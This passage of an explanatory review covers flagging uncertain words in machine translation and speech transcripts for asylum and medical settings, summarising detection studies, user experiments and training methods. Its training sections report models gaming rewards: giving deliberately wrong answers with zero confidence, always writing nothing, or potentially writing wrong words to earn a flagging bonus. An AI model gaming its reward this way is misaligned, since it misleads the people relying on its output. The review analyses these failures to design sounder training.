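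Catching a constant error requires information from outside the model, such as the speaker's answer to a question or the output of a different system. When Popov and colleagues combined error checkers, three different models reached an F1 of 52.1%, compared with 50.8% for three runs with more randomness. This small gain gives some support for using different systems, but models trained on much the same text may share a mistake, as the Whisper models did with their invented phrases.

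### Questions about the source and the backtranslation

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, designed a checker for people who cannot read the language they are translating into. It works in four steps:

1. A language model lists the facts in the source sentence, and a second model removes any that the sentence doesn't support.
2. A language model turns these facts into questions, about three per sentence.
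3. It answers each question twice, from the source and from a backtranslation.
4. A program compares each pair of answers and averages the results.

For "Take fifteen milligrams with food", a question could be "How many milligrams should the patient take?" If the answer is "fifteen milligrams" from the source and "fifty milligrams" from the backtranslation, the user sees that the dose is in doubt. About a quarter of the questions in the tests were about quantities, which suits doses well. In the Kansas traffic stop, a question about what the officer wanted to do with the car would have produced the answers "search it" and "find it".

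Ki and colleagues first tested the method on errors that GPT-4o had inserted into correct translations of Covid-19 information. Answers overlapped least, at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the meaning of a phrase had been changed, compared with 0.82 when the only error was a misspelling. The method had trouble with changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small".

On real errors in biomedical translations, the differences almost disappeared. The average overlap was 0.74 for translations with only neutral marks and 0.69 for those with a critical error. Part of the reason is that the program averages the overlap across all the answers for a sentence. "Fifteen milligrams" and "fifty milligrams" share one of their two words, so that pair scores 0.5. If the other three answers match perfectly, the sentence scores 0.875, well above the average for translations with only neutral marks.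 For a pivotal word, it would be better to leave out the average and show any difference in the answer that contains the word.

For AskQE's main result, Ki and colleagues simulated a user who accepts or rejects each translation according to its score, and compared these decisions with the errors that professional translators had marked. Decisions based on AskQE were right 75.75% of the time, against 63.77% for xCOMET's overall score and 68.85% for a direct comparison of the source and backtranslation. But a cruder version of AskQE, which rejected a translation only if more than five answers differed, was right 74.19% of the time. There were only 3.4 questions per sentence on average, so that version can only have rejected very few translations. Accepting every translation would probably have been right about as often, so the 75.75% is weak evidence that AskQE finds dangerous errors.

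Ki and colleagues expect backtranslation mostly to add errors, which would make the method too cautious. That holds for many words, but not when one word in the source language covers two in the other, such as the everyday Tamil word for both foot and leg. If the translation wrongly has "leg", the backtranslation will use the same Tamil word, so the answers will match and the method will miss the error. All their tests also translated from English. To check English translations of Pashto statements, an asylum office would need a model that can reliably write and answer questions about Pashto text.

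### Critical error detection

The methods so far look for errors of every kind. Critical error detection is the narrower task of deciding whether a sentence's translation contains an error that seriously changes the meaning. WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation, ran competitions on this task in 2021 and 2022, and researchers still usually test their methods on data from those competitions.

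*Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) compared three approaches on English–German sentences. The first results column shows the best of several small multilingual models that the researchers trained on the task. GPT-4o was told only to answer with one of two labels. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, was trained further on about 170,000 labelled pairs. The figures are F1 scores for sentences with a critical error.

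| Test set | Best small model | GPT-4o with instructions only | GPT-4o-mini after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2021 | 59% | 55% | 65% |
| WMT 2022 | 88% | 52% | 91% |
| SynCED-EnDe 2025 | 89% | 96% | 94% |

A witness statement is more likely to resemble the 2021 sentences, which contain subtler changes of meaning than the 2022 ones. The best F1 on the 2021 sentences was only 65%, from a model trained on similar data. The 2022 results look good enough for practical use, especially since only 5.5% of those sentences contained an error, but Chopra and colleagues attribute the higher scores to clearer clues in the text. Many of the errors in the 2025 set are artificial, and half of its sentences contain an error.

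Training helped some models much more than others. On the 2022 set, it raised Llama-3.1-8B from 12% to 87%, but GPT-OSS-20B got to only 39%. The small models had already reached 88%, so a large language model isn't obviously worth the extra cost for clear-cut errors.

The detector also labels whole sentences, so it would not tell a caseworker which word to question. It does not take into account the decision the reader has to make, so it could well accept "I don't know that" where the correct translation is "I didn't know that".

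### When the source leaves the matter open

A translation can also be uncertain because the source is ambiguous. A good system should be uncertain at such a point, however proficient it is in both languages.

Most of the evidence concerns gender. English "the mechanic" doesn't reveal whether the mechanic is a man or a woman, but Spanish has to choose between "el mecánico" and "la mecánica". Staliūnaitė and colleagues used 1,584 sentences in which a later pronoun was "he", "she" or "they". A model should be confident after "he" or "she" and unsure after "they", which leaves the matter open. For OPUS-MT, the average uncertainty over 128 samples per sentence was:

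| Translation into | Gender stated | Gender left open |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| French | 1.79 | 1.43 |
| Ukrainian | 1.96 | 2.16 |
| Russian | 1.56 | 1.68 |

The right-hand number should be clearly higher in every row, but it was lower in Spanish and French, even though OPUS-MT translates into these languages better than into the other two. The measure covers all differences between the samples, including some unrelated to gender, but the problem is again clear in the mechanic example, where every sample in all four languages made the mechanic a man after "they".

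The researchers also tested a version of OPUS-MT adjusted with other researchers' methods to reduce gender bias. In Ukrainian, this version made the mechanic a woman in every sample, whether the source sentence used "she" or "they". The adjustment removed the stereotype, but the output was just as certain for "they", which doesn't specify the mechanic's gender.

OPUS-MT is an older and fairly small model, but *ConGA* (2026) reports the same tendency in two translation systems built on large language models. They mostly chose masculine forms, with high confidence, when the English source did not specify gender.

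The same gap can occur in translation into English. Dari and Haitian Creole each have one everyday pronoun for both "he" and "she", so the "he" in a translation such as "he told me to leave" may be a guess. The pronoun is pivotal if a claim depends on whether the applicant's father or mother made the threat, and on this evidence the model may give "he" a high probability. The Tamil words for brothers and the English word "uncle" pose the same difficulty, but these studies tested only gender.

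Because the model's confidence is a poor guide here, a system would do better to look directly for missing information. A developer can list known mismatches between two languages, such as pronouns and kinship terms, and have the system check whether the conversation has already supplied the detail the translation needs. If it hasn't, the system can ask the speaker or mark the translation "he or she", regardless of the probability the model assigns to "he".

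### Languages without test data

None of these tests has results for Pashto, Dari or Haitian Creole. Popov and colleagues cover six language pairs, all drawn from large European languages and Chinese, and Chopra and colleagues cover only English–German. The 70 language pairs that Almaghout and colleagues annotated for their test set include none of the three. Published results therefore don't show what share of wrong pivotal words any of these signals would catch in an Afghan or Haitian asylum claim.

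Results from other less-resourced languages suggest that performance would be worse. In translation between English and Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, two human annotators agreed with each other far more than any of the four models agreed with them. In English–Maasai, the annotators hardly agreed with each other or with the models. That is a harder problem, because researchers need reliable human judgements to measure whether a detector works. AskQE did separate serious errors from small ones in Tagalog, but GPT-4o had inserted those errors into good translations, so the result provides little evidence about the mistakes that a weak translation model makes by itself.

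A checker can misjudge a whole document when the translation is in the wrong variety of a language. About 60% of the translations that Almaghout and colleagues examined were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian Arabic that the task required. Human annotators followed the instructions and gave these translations zero. The models had the same instructions but gave them high scores because the meaning was right. A checker might make a similar mistake with Dari, which is closely related to the Persian of Iran, and approve a consent form full of Iranian terms that an Afghan patient doesn't know.

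Human annotations can be unreliable for widely spoken languages too. In English–Hindi and English–Thai, two rounds of human annotation agreed no better than chance, while Gemini 2.5 Flash matched one round much more closely than the other. Almaghout and colleagues suspect that one round was faulty in each language pair. A team testing flags in Pashto would therefore need at least two qualified annotators for every text, and a way to settle their disagreements, before setting a threshold for flagging individual words.

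## Experiments with people who are shown warnings

A correct flag helps only if someone notices it, believes it and works out what to do. Most experiments with these warnings have used written translations. They suggest that the best form of warning depends mainly on which of the two languages a person can read.

### Doctors who cannot read the translation

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, asked 65 doctors who knew no Chinese whether they would give patients discharge instructions machine-translated into Chinese. The researchers chose 28 sentences from six real sets of emergency department instructions, favouring complex sentences and words with several meanings, and ran them through Google Translate. Three doctors who read both languages judged 15 of the translations adequate and rated the clinical risk of each translation,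 putting nine at moderate or higher.

The 65 doctors first saw each English sentence with only its Chinese translation. They decided whether to hand over the translation and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then repeated the task with one of two aids. Thirty saw a quality estimation model's label for the translation: consistent with the source, keeping most of the meaning, or keeping only some of it. The other 35 saw a backtranslation.

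The main measure rewards being right and penalises being confidently wrong:

confidence-weighted accuracy = average over all sentences of ±(confidence ÷ 5)

The score is positive for a right decision and negative for a wrong one, so a right decision made with a confidence of 3 scores 0.6 and a wrong one made with a confidence of 5 scores −1. The reported results are apparently multiplied by 100. The labels raised the average from 11.2 to 19.6, while backtranslation raised it only from 7.9 to 8.6, which could easily be chance. Even 19.6 is not high, since a doctor who judged 60% of the sentences correctly and was fully confident every time would score 20.

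The results for individual sentences look very different. Mehandru and colleagues published seven of them, shortened here:

| Instruction | Clinical risk of the translation | Right decision with backtranslation | Right decision with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume two epilepsy drugs and take a third for a week | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Take two antibiotics, with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
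| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| A vasovagal response made you faint | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Do not drink or drive after taking Norco | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The labels did badly on these sentences partly because the model behind them misjudged the translations. It rated two of the nine risky translations as consistent with the source and gave five more the middle label, including both of the high-risk ones. So the doctors deciding about the antibiotics read that the translation kept most of the meaning, but not whether the missing part was a dose or a polite phrase. A backtranslation at least shows doctors which words have changed, and they know what the instruction should say.

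Labels still scored better overall because they helped doctors accept good translations, which made up just over half of the set. In the overall score, refusing a good translation counts as much as handing over a dangerous one. Under the rule that a harmful error can count a hundred times as much as a check, backtranslation would probably have been the better aid for these instructions.

Doctors who had seen labels nevertheless said they would be more confident using the system in their clinical work, with an average rating of 2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for those who had seen backtranslations. The second score may be lower partly because backtranslation worked as intended and showed doctors how often Google Translate went wrong.

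Backtranslation can also miss errors. Only 31% of the doctors who used it made the right decision about the painkillers to avoid. Mehandru and colleagues don't explain why, but the backtranslation may have read correctly even though the Chinese was wrong, as can happen with the Tamil word that means both foot and leg.

### Neighbours and Spanish translations

Ki and colleagues compared four kinds of feedback, including the question-and-answer tables from their own AskQE method. They recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish and analysed the answers of 72, 18 for each kind of feedback. Each participant read 20 English sentences about Covid-19 with Spanish translations, and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual person to review it. Bilingual annotators judged half of the translations safe to share. Participants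 decided once without help and again with feedback.

| Feedback | Right decisions before | Right decisions after | Gain in percentage points | Right decisions after, bad translations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET's highlights on the Spanish | 59.3% | 64.7% | 5.4 | 54.6% |
| Short assessment by a language model | 63.4% | 69.3% | 5.9 | 68.1% |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 11.3 | 62.2% |
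| Question-and-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 10.6 | 68.7% |

Ki and colleagues report significant gains, relative to starting accuracy, of 9.3% for the language model's assessments, 18.7% for backtranslation and 16.1% for the tables. They conclude that everything except highlights helped and that the tables helped most. The table group finished with the highest accuracy, but it also started with the highest, and backtranslation produced a slightly larger gain. The gains from highlights and the assessments were similar, although only the assessments' gain was statistically significant. It is safer to say that accuracy rose about twice as much with the two aids that let people compare meanings for themselves as with the two that gave a verdict.

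The language model's assessments led people to abandon a right decision for a wrong one in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7.2% for backtranslation and 7.8% for the tables. They helped people spot bad translations but also seem to have made them more suspicious of good ones. Participants still rated the assessments exactly as helpful as backtranslation and the tables.

Without feedback, participants correctly judged 51% of the bad translations, no better than chance. With the tables, they still approved 31% of them. The translations contained inserted errors, which AskQE exposes more easily than real ones, so a hospital or a council should probably expect smaller gains.

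Some participants liked that the highlights showed them where to look. But two found them largely unhelpful, because the marks appeared on Spanish words they couldn't read. One wrote that highlights would help nobody "except people who already know Spanish".

### Professional translators and planted errors

In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested highlights on 42 professional translators, who knew both languages. In the main task, 24 of them corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. The others prepared some of the highlights or judged the results. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors in the text, such as swapped numbers, a wrong acronym and a deleted negation.

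Six translators worked without highlights, and three other groups of six each saw a different kind of highlight. The first group saw highlights from xCOMET, and the second saw highlights based on variation under dropout. To imitate a very good detector, the third group's highlights marked passages that at least two of three earlier editors had changed.

| Source of the highlights | Planted errors with a highlight | Planted errors corrected | Translators who restored the deleted negation |
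|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | None | 44% | 3 of 6 |
| Earlier editors' changes | 65% | 63% | 2 of 6 |
| Variation under dropout | 100% | 60% | 2 of 6 |
| xCOMET | 62% | 60% | 3 of 6 |

Translators with highlights corrected 16 to 19 percentage points more of the planted errors, a useful improvement. But the dropout row shows that they still left 40% of the errors in the text, even though every planted error was highlighted and they had the English source beside it.

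Of the errors in these experiments, the deleted negation is the most like a lost "not" in a witness statement. "No significant differences" had become "significant differences", and highlights didn't help anyone notice. Six translators per group are far too few to be conclusive, but the result doesn't support the idea that a simple mark is enough to help people catch an error in a small word.

Highlights may also draw attention away from errors they miss. xCOMET failed to mark one planted addition, and only three of the six translators who saw its highlights corrected it, compared with all six who worked without highlights. The numbers are again tiny, but a reader could reasonably assume that unmarked text has been checked.

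Most of the translators said highlights did not help them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction". Some decided to ignore them and check every sentence. Of the six who had the earlier editors' marks, only one found highlights helpful, so a more accurate detector might not persuade many more translators that highlights help.

### Why highlights helped translators but not neighbours

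Ki and colleagues and Sarti and colleagues used the same version of xCOMET, so the quality of the detector is unlikely to explain the difference in their results. The studies differed most in what people could do with a highlight. A Dutch translator who sees "significante verschillen" highlighted can check the English, see "no significant differences" and put back the missing "geen". An English speaker who doesn't read Spanish learns from a highlight only that something may be wrong with the word. She also needs something that shows her what the Spanish might mean instead, such as a backtranslation or a pair of answers.

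The comparison is imperfect because the neighbours accepted or rejected whole sentences while the translators rewrote them, and the texts and errors were different. But the two complaints about unreadable Spanish point to the same explanation.

A simpler cause of the gap between the translators' results and their opinions is that they could see every highlight on a correct word, but not which planted errors they would have overlooked without the highlights. They left most of the highlighted text unchanged. A hospital that asked its translators whether to keep such a tool would probably hear that it was a nuisance, even if it was preventing errors. It is worth asking users for their opinion, but the errors that get through also need to be counted.

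### Readers who have only the translation

The doctors and neighbours understood the original because it was in English, whereas an asylum caseworker reading an English translation of a Pashto statement understands only the translation and can't tell whether it is right.

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied people in roughly this position but showed them no warnings. At a language museum in Washington, 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find something she had lost. They read her Spanish messages with English translations and, for each message, chose which of two pictures showed the place she described. Two of the four translations contained errors. In one, "I stepped on letters and signs of many languages" had become "Write letters and signs of many languages". The message described a floor covered in characters,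 but the English suggested a wall of handwritten notes.

Visitors who knew Spanish well chose correctly regardless of the error. Those with some Spanish or none did significantly worse when an error changed the meaning in a way that affected the choice. Their confidence hardly differed between good and bad translations. Xiao and colleagues found that these visitors often relied on a translation because they had no way to check it, not because they believed it was right.

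That finding affects what a flag should contain. Such readers may already suspect that machine translation can be wrong, and a general notice doesn't help them check it. After losing points because of an error, more visitors tried comparing the English with the Spanish, but this didn't help those who knew little Spanish. The task was a game with nothing at stake, so a caseworker might be more careful, but care wouldn't help her check a translation from Pashto if she can't read the language.

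People who know both languages don't necessarily look for errors. In *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging* (2026), only 13% of the participants, who spoke Chinese or Spanish, revised one flawed translation. The researchers think the rest probably didn't notice the problem, and they describe the overall pattern as excessive trust. Bilingual readers like these could act on a mark that flagged uncertain words.

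### When people stop looking at flags

In hospitals, alarm fatigue is when staff hear so many false alarms that they stop responding. The closest evidence for flagged words comes from an experiment with 36 German speakers, which Kuhn and colleagues ran after their tests of confidence scores. Participants corrected three Whisper transcripts while listening to the recordings. One had no marks, one had a wavy red line under about 4% of the words, and one had the line under 13% to 21%.

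The marks made no measurable difference to the share of errors participants removed, which was 47% without marks, 48% with a few and 45% with many. But the number of marks did affect which words participants changed. With few marks, the odds that they would change a word were 2.6 times as high if it was underlined. With many, they were not significantly more likely to change underlined words than others. Ten people commented that the marks were irritating, and seven said they had started to ignore them after a while.

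The recordings in this collection are three minutes long, so people gave up on the marks within minutes, while an asylum interview can last for hours. But participants had to keep pace with the audio and could not replay it. A lawyer with time to click on an underlined word and hear it again might find the same marks much more useful. Kuhn and colleagues doubt this because the scores behind the marks were so unreliable.

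These results help estimate one unknown in the cost rule, the chance that a flag leads to a repair. In the earlier example of a hearing with 300 pivotal words, people had to repair at least 18% of the flagged errors for the flags to be worthwhile. Translators who saw dropout highlights corrected 60% of the planted errors, and those without highlights corrected 44%, so the highlights added 16 percentage points, which would fall just short of that threshold.

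The comparison is rough, and it is biased against highlights in one respect, because the example used the burden of asking the speaker a question, which is greater than that of a mark on a page. The 44% also came from professionals who were checking every sentence. A flag could add much more if nobody would otherwise check the text. Still, the comparison suggests that an office that already pays for a full bilingual review should expect only a modest benefit from highlights and should use few of them.

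### Flags that people hear

A person who can't read, or who is looking at a patient instead of a screen, needs an audible flag. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2024), 48 native English speakers read short sentences aloud. Google's speech recogniser transcribed each sentence, a synthetic voice read the transcript back once, and the participant had to say whether it matched the original sentence.

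| Read-back | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Everything at normal speed | 80% |
| Everything slowed down | 76% |
| Only low-confidence transcripts slowed down | 85% |
| A beep before low-confidence transcripts | 79% |

The only statistically reliable difference was between slowing everything and slowing only the doubtful transcripts. Selective slowing therefore looks promising, but the study doesn't prove that it beats an ordinary read-back. Selective slowing added 7% to the total time, compared with 20% for the beep. Its advantage may be that people hear the doubtful words more clearly, whereas a beep only warns them of a possible error.

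Participants found it harder to locate an error than to notice that there was one. Across all conditions, they located 62% of missing words and 49% of substituted ones, but only 2% of added ones, although they had the correct sentence in front of them. An applicant listening to a whole statement would have to rely on memory. Reading a doubtful sentence back more slowly may therefore help her catch a missing "not", but it can't be relied on to reveal an added word. Asking her directly about that word would be a better check.

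### Choosing the form and the audience

A flag should go to someone who can resolve the uncertainty, in a form they can use. This table summarizes what the experiments and interpreters' practice suggest.

| Person | What they have to go on | Form most likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant or patient | What they meant, but not the other language | A question in their own language, read aloud if necessary |
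| Interviewing officer | The translation, with the speaker still present | Both possible readings and a suggested question |
| Clinician sending written instructions | The original, but not the translation | Paired answers about the drug, dose and timing |
| Bilingual reviewer | Both texts | A mark on the word, beside the original |
| Judge or later caseworker | The record, after the speaker has gone | A note with the original word, both readings and the place in the recording |

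Only the rows for the clinician and the reviewer rest on experiments, and the people tested were not doing their real jobs. The other rows are inferences. Ki and colleagues point out that people who read only the language of the translation would need different feedback, because the explanations would have to be in that language and backtranslation would not suit them. The English-speaking caseworker could not read a backtranslation into Pashto, but the applicant could use it to check whether the text still describes what happened to her.

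The best way to flag the Afghan applicant's "I" or "we" is to ask her in Pashto which she meant before she submits the statement. The record should keep the question and her answer, so that a judge can see that she confirmed the word. If nobody asks, the English should read "[I / we] hid in the cellar", with the Pashto word beside it. A red line under "we" would be the worst choice, because the judge would know that the word was doubtful but not that "I" would remove the contradiction.

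Showing an alternative reading also makes the text slower to read and may suggest an idea the speaker never expressed. If a transcript offers "[did / didn't] sign it" when the recording is clear, a careless reader could pick the version that suits the case. Alternatives are therefore best kept for words where the second reading would change the decision. For ordinary doubts, a link to the recording is less intrusive.

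Asking the speaker can also fail, because the same recogniser transcribes the answer. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) describes a system that asks about the particular stretch it had trouble with. In one of its reported failures, the system asked what came before "so we", and the speaker replied "For I yeah the whistle". The recogniser transcribed this as "For hell yeah, the whistle", and the corrected transcript still began with "The whistle". In another example, the question recovered everything that was missing except an "uh". For a pivotal word, offering a choice between two meanings, on a screen or in speech, should be safer than asking for a repetition. The system should then show or read back what it has recorded.

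When a clinician is sending instructions, the evidence favours comparing meanings by extracting the few facts that matter, such as the drug, the dose and how often to take it, from both the original and the backtranslation, and showing the two sets of answers side by side. *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this in speech. In its study of English speakers' requests translated for Portuguese speakers, question-and-answer checks predicted how usable people found the translations much better than standard quality scores did. The study evaluated translations, but did not test whether such checks help people make decisions.

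A bilingual reviewer needs less explanation, but should know what the marks leave out. It would be sensible for the reviewer to read the whole text before seeing the marks, which would reduce the risk of skipping unmarked errors. Nobody in these experiments worked that way, so this too needs testing. *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat, 2023) describes highlights designed for bilingual people who are not professional translators. These show which phrases differ between the source and the translation, so the reader sees both sides of a possible error. This could also help with omissions, because a program can highlight "not" in the source even when the translation contains no word to mark.

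Some decisions are too serious for any of these forms of warning. The system should refuse to translate a request for consent, like the one in the Kansas stop, because a busy person may misinterpret a warning, as many participants in these experiments did.

### What nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to have tested flags on individual words in a live interview. The participants described here worked alone, mostly at a screen, and nobody was waiting for them to finish. In an asylum interview, an officer has to listen, type and plan the next question while the applicant may be describing torture. Flags could be harder to notice in those conditions, or so disruptive that the officer turns them off. They might also be easier to resolve, because the officer can ask the applicant what they meant. Existing results don't show which of these effects would be stronger.

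Interpreted speech is also untested. When an applicant speaks Tamil and a human interpreter speaks English, the recogniser may transcribe only the English. If the interpreter chooses "leg" for "kal" and says it clearly, the recogniser will probably give the word a high confidence score. The officer might then trust the interpretation more because nothing was flagged, although the system had checked only the interpreter's pronunciation. Interpreters who already fear looking incompetent might also ask fewer questions if a screen flagged their words in front of everyone.

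Perhaps the most important gap in the research is how flags affect the way people judge a speaker. Asylum decisions often depend on whether an official believes the applicant. A transcript full of marks could make her seem vague or evasive, even when the cause was a bad microphone. Speech recognisers make more mistakes with some accents than with others, so people who already struggle to be understood could be flagged more often. In the museum experiment, visitors were less willing to use the translator again after awkward English that preserved the meaning than after a harmless error of meaning. If officials react to awkward or heavily marked testimony in the same way, they may hold it against the applicant instead of the machine.

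The effect could also be the opposite. A judge who sees "[August / September]" may, as intended, stop treating the two months as a contradiction, but she might also excuse a real contradiction because the word was flagged. An experiment that counted only corrected errors would miss both outcomes, since neither the applicant nor the judge would have changed the transcript.

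## Training a model to flag the right words

Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to flag doubtful words. A translation model learns from pairs of a source sentence x and one reference translation y, and developers adjust it to make log p(y | x) as high as possible across all the pairs. A recogniser learns from recordings and transcripts in the same way. This encourages sensible probabilities. If speakers say "did" in half of a group of similar muffled recordings and "didn't" in the other half, the model does best by giving each word a probability of about 0.5. But every reference transcript contains one word or the other, so the model learns to write "did" or "didn't" and never "[did / didn't]".

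Researchers also tend to remove marks of doubt when they prepare their data. When Barański and colleagues built HALAS from earnings-call clips, they first discarded those tagged "inaudible". They still had to mark 14% of the examples as inaudible when they corrected the remaining transcripts. A model trained on transcripts with guesses in such places will learn to guess.

The usual scores also encourage guessing. Word error rate counts "[inaudible]" in place of a word as an error, while a guess has a chance of being right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about accuracy-only tests of language models.

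### Learning to write nothing

The simplest change is to add recordings without speech to the training data and give them empty transcripts. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) first looked for the parts of Whisper that cause most of the invented text. Each layer of its decoder has 20 attention heads, which work in parallel to select the information used to predict the next token. When they switched off three of these heads, Whisper large v3 wrote text for 24% of short recordings of street noise, down from almost 100%.

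They then switched the three heads back on and retrained only those, using 105 hours of noise and music with empty transcripts. Whisper now wrote text for 15.5% of the noise recordings, and its word error rate on clear audiobooks rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%. Retraining the whole decoder on the same data eliminated nearly all the invented text but raised the word error rate on real speech to 100%. Every training example had an empty transcript, so the model could succeed in training by always writing nothing.

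Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found a milder form of this problem in a version of Whisper adapted to Malay and trained partly on recordings without speech. The adapted model wrote words for only 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 89.9% for Whisper large v3. But when a voice actually said a phrase that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching", the adapted model transcribed it 41.1% of the time, compared with 69.8% for large v3. It also wrote nothing for 58% of clips of repeated speech. A model trained this way might therefore delete a driver's consent, since "yes" and "okay" are common inventions, or a witness's "no, no, no".

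To remedy this, Zolkepli added 22,845 synthetic recordings of the same phrases, so that the training data included each phrase both as an invention and as real speech. He trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included these recordings. The recordings reduced invented words in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The best model wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without speech, down from 99.9%, and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. However, its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 0.305 to 0.398, and the spoken phrases in the test were also synthetic.

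Barański and colleagues object that researchers have mostly tested such fixes on non-speech or artificially corrupted audio. Their own results provide some evidence about real speech. On the difficult HALAS clips, CrisperWhisper invented text about half as often as Whisper large v2, the model it was based on.

If a model leaves out a faint "not" without flagging the gap, the reader sees an ordinary sentence. A developer could use similar training to teach a model to return an empty transcript for silence and "[inaudible]" for speech that nobody can make out. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zolkepli tried this.

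### Learning to score each word

The retrained copy of Whisper that scores each word learned from Whisper's own mistakes. Aggarwal and colleagues ran Whisper on recordings that already had transcripts, lined up the two texts, and labelled each of Whisper's words as right (a = 1) or wrong (a = 0). They then trained the copy to give each word a score q that keeps this loss low:

loss = −Σ over words of [a log q + (1 − a) log(1 − q)]

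The more confident the score on a wrong word, the more it adds to the loss. A score of 0.99 adds 4.6, while a score of 0.6 adds 0.9. The method doesn't require anyone to annotate doubt. It doesn't work as well for translation, because a good translation can differ from the reference in almost every word, so people have to mark the errors.

The developer can bring in stakes by multiplying each word's term by a weight, such as 1 for "um" and 100 for a dose. This makes the model devote more of its capacity to doses. The weight should depend on the type of word and not on whether the word is wrong. If only the errors counted 100 times, the best score for a word with a true error chance of p would treat that chance as

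100p ÷ (100p + 1 − p)

A dose with a 1.25% chance of being wrong would then appear to have a 56% chance. The words would still be in the right order from least to most doubtful, but the cost rule needs the real probability.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Language models usually learn to state their confidence, in words or numbers, through reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a lucky guess scores the same as a well-founded answer.

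A proper scoring rule fixes this by giving the best average score to the true probability. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome a:

Brier score = (q − a)²

Lower is better. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p, so the model does best by stating the true probability.

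The second term creates a loophole. It is also zero when p = 0, so a model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for a right answer:

reward = a − (q − a)²

The expected reward is then p² − (q − p)². It is still highest when q = p, and it now rises with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

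The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 20,000 questions, some of which lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. Its expected calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and its accuracy was almost the same (62.1% versus 63.0%).

Giving the Brier score too much weight in the reward can make the model less accurate. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) doubled that weight. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model honestly reports p as its confidence, the expected reward is then 2p² − p. This is negative whenever p is below one half, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores better. On the hardest questions in one set, accuracy fell from 21% to 10%, and on the easiest from 63% to 53%. The model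 sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. When the Brier score was the whole reward, accuracy was close to zero on all four sets.

Reinforcement learning may be unnecessary for scoring single words. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that training directly on a scoring rule reaches the same optimum with less random variation when the right label is known. Aggarwal and colleagues did this for speech, using a loss that is a proper scoring rule. Reinforcement learning is more useful when the model has to choose an action, such as asking a question.

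### When flagging everything pays

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to flagging a word while writing it, in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. They trained a language model to write a marker meaning "uncertain" at the point in its reasoning where it was unsure of a fact. The reward for a right answer was 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, and the reward for a wrong answer was −2 without the marker and 0 with it.

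Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59% after training. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but some of that gain may come from better formatting, because the original model completed the required answer line only 59% of the time, while the trained model almost always did.

These rewards imply a threshold. If the chance of error is p, the marker pays when

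3.5(1 − p) > 5(1 − p) − 2p

or when p is above about 43%. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one, which puts the threshold at 50%. Either might suit a quiz, but a dose needs a threshold of about 1.25%. Tan and colleagues describe a scheme, proposed by Kalai and colleagues, in which a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points if the model should answer only when its confidence is above t. At 98.75%, one wrong dose costs as much as 79 right ones earn.

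Such a large penalty can make a model flag everything. Suppose a transcript has 100 pivotal words, two of them wrong. The penalty for an error that stays in the text is 100 points. Asking about a flagged error fixes it 80% of the time, so the average penalty for a flagged error is 20 points. The selective model in this table flags five words, one of which is wrong.

| Model | Reward if flags are free | Reward if each flag costs 1 |
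|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | −200 | −200 |
| Flags five words | −120 | −125 |
| Flags all 100 words | −40 | −140 |

If flags carry no penalty, training will push the model towards flagging all 100 words. A penalty of one point per flag gives the selective model the best score of the three. Any penalty between about 0.84 and 16 points would have the same effect, but it should reflect the actual burden of a question. If the selective model needed 30 flags to find its one error, it would score −150, and flagging everything would be better. This is correct under the flagging rule, because 2% of these words are wrong and the threshold is 1.25%.

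The same reward can account for stakes by giving each word its own loss, so that flagging "um" earns nothing. A flagged error must always score worse than a correct word, because a bonus for every flagged error would reward the model for writing wrong words and then flagging them. Omitted pivotal words must also count as errors, or the model could avoid the penalty by deleting low-confidence words.

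### Training with translation errors

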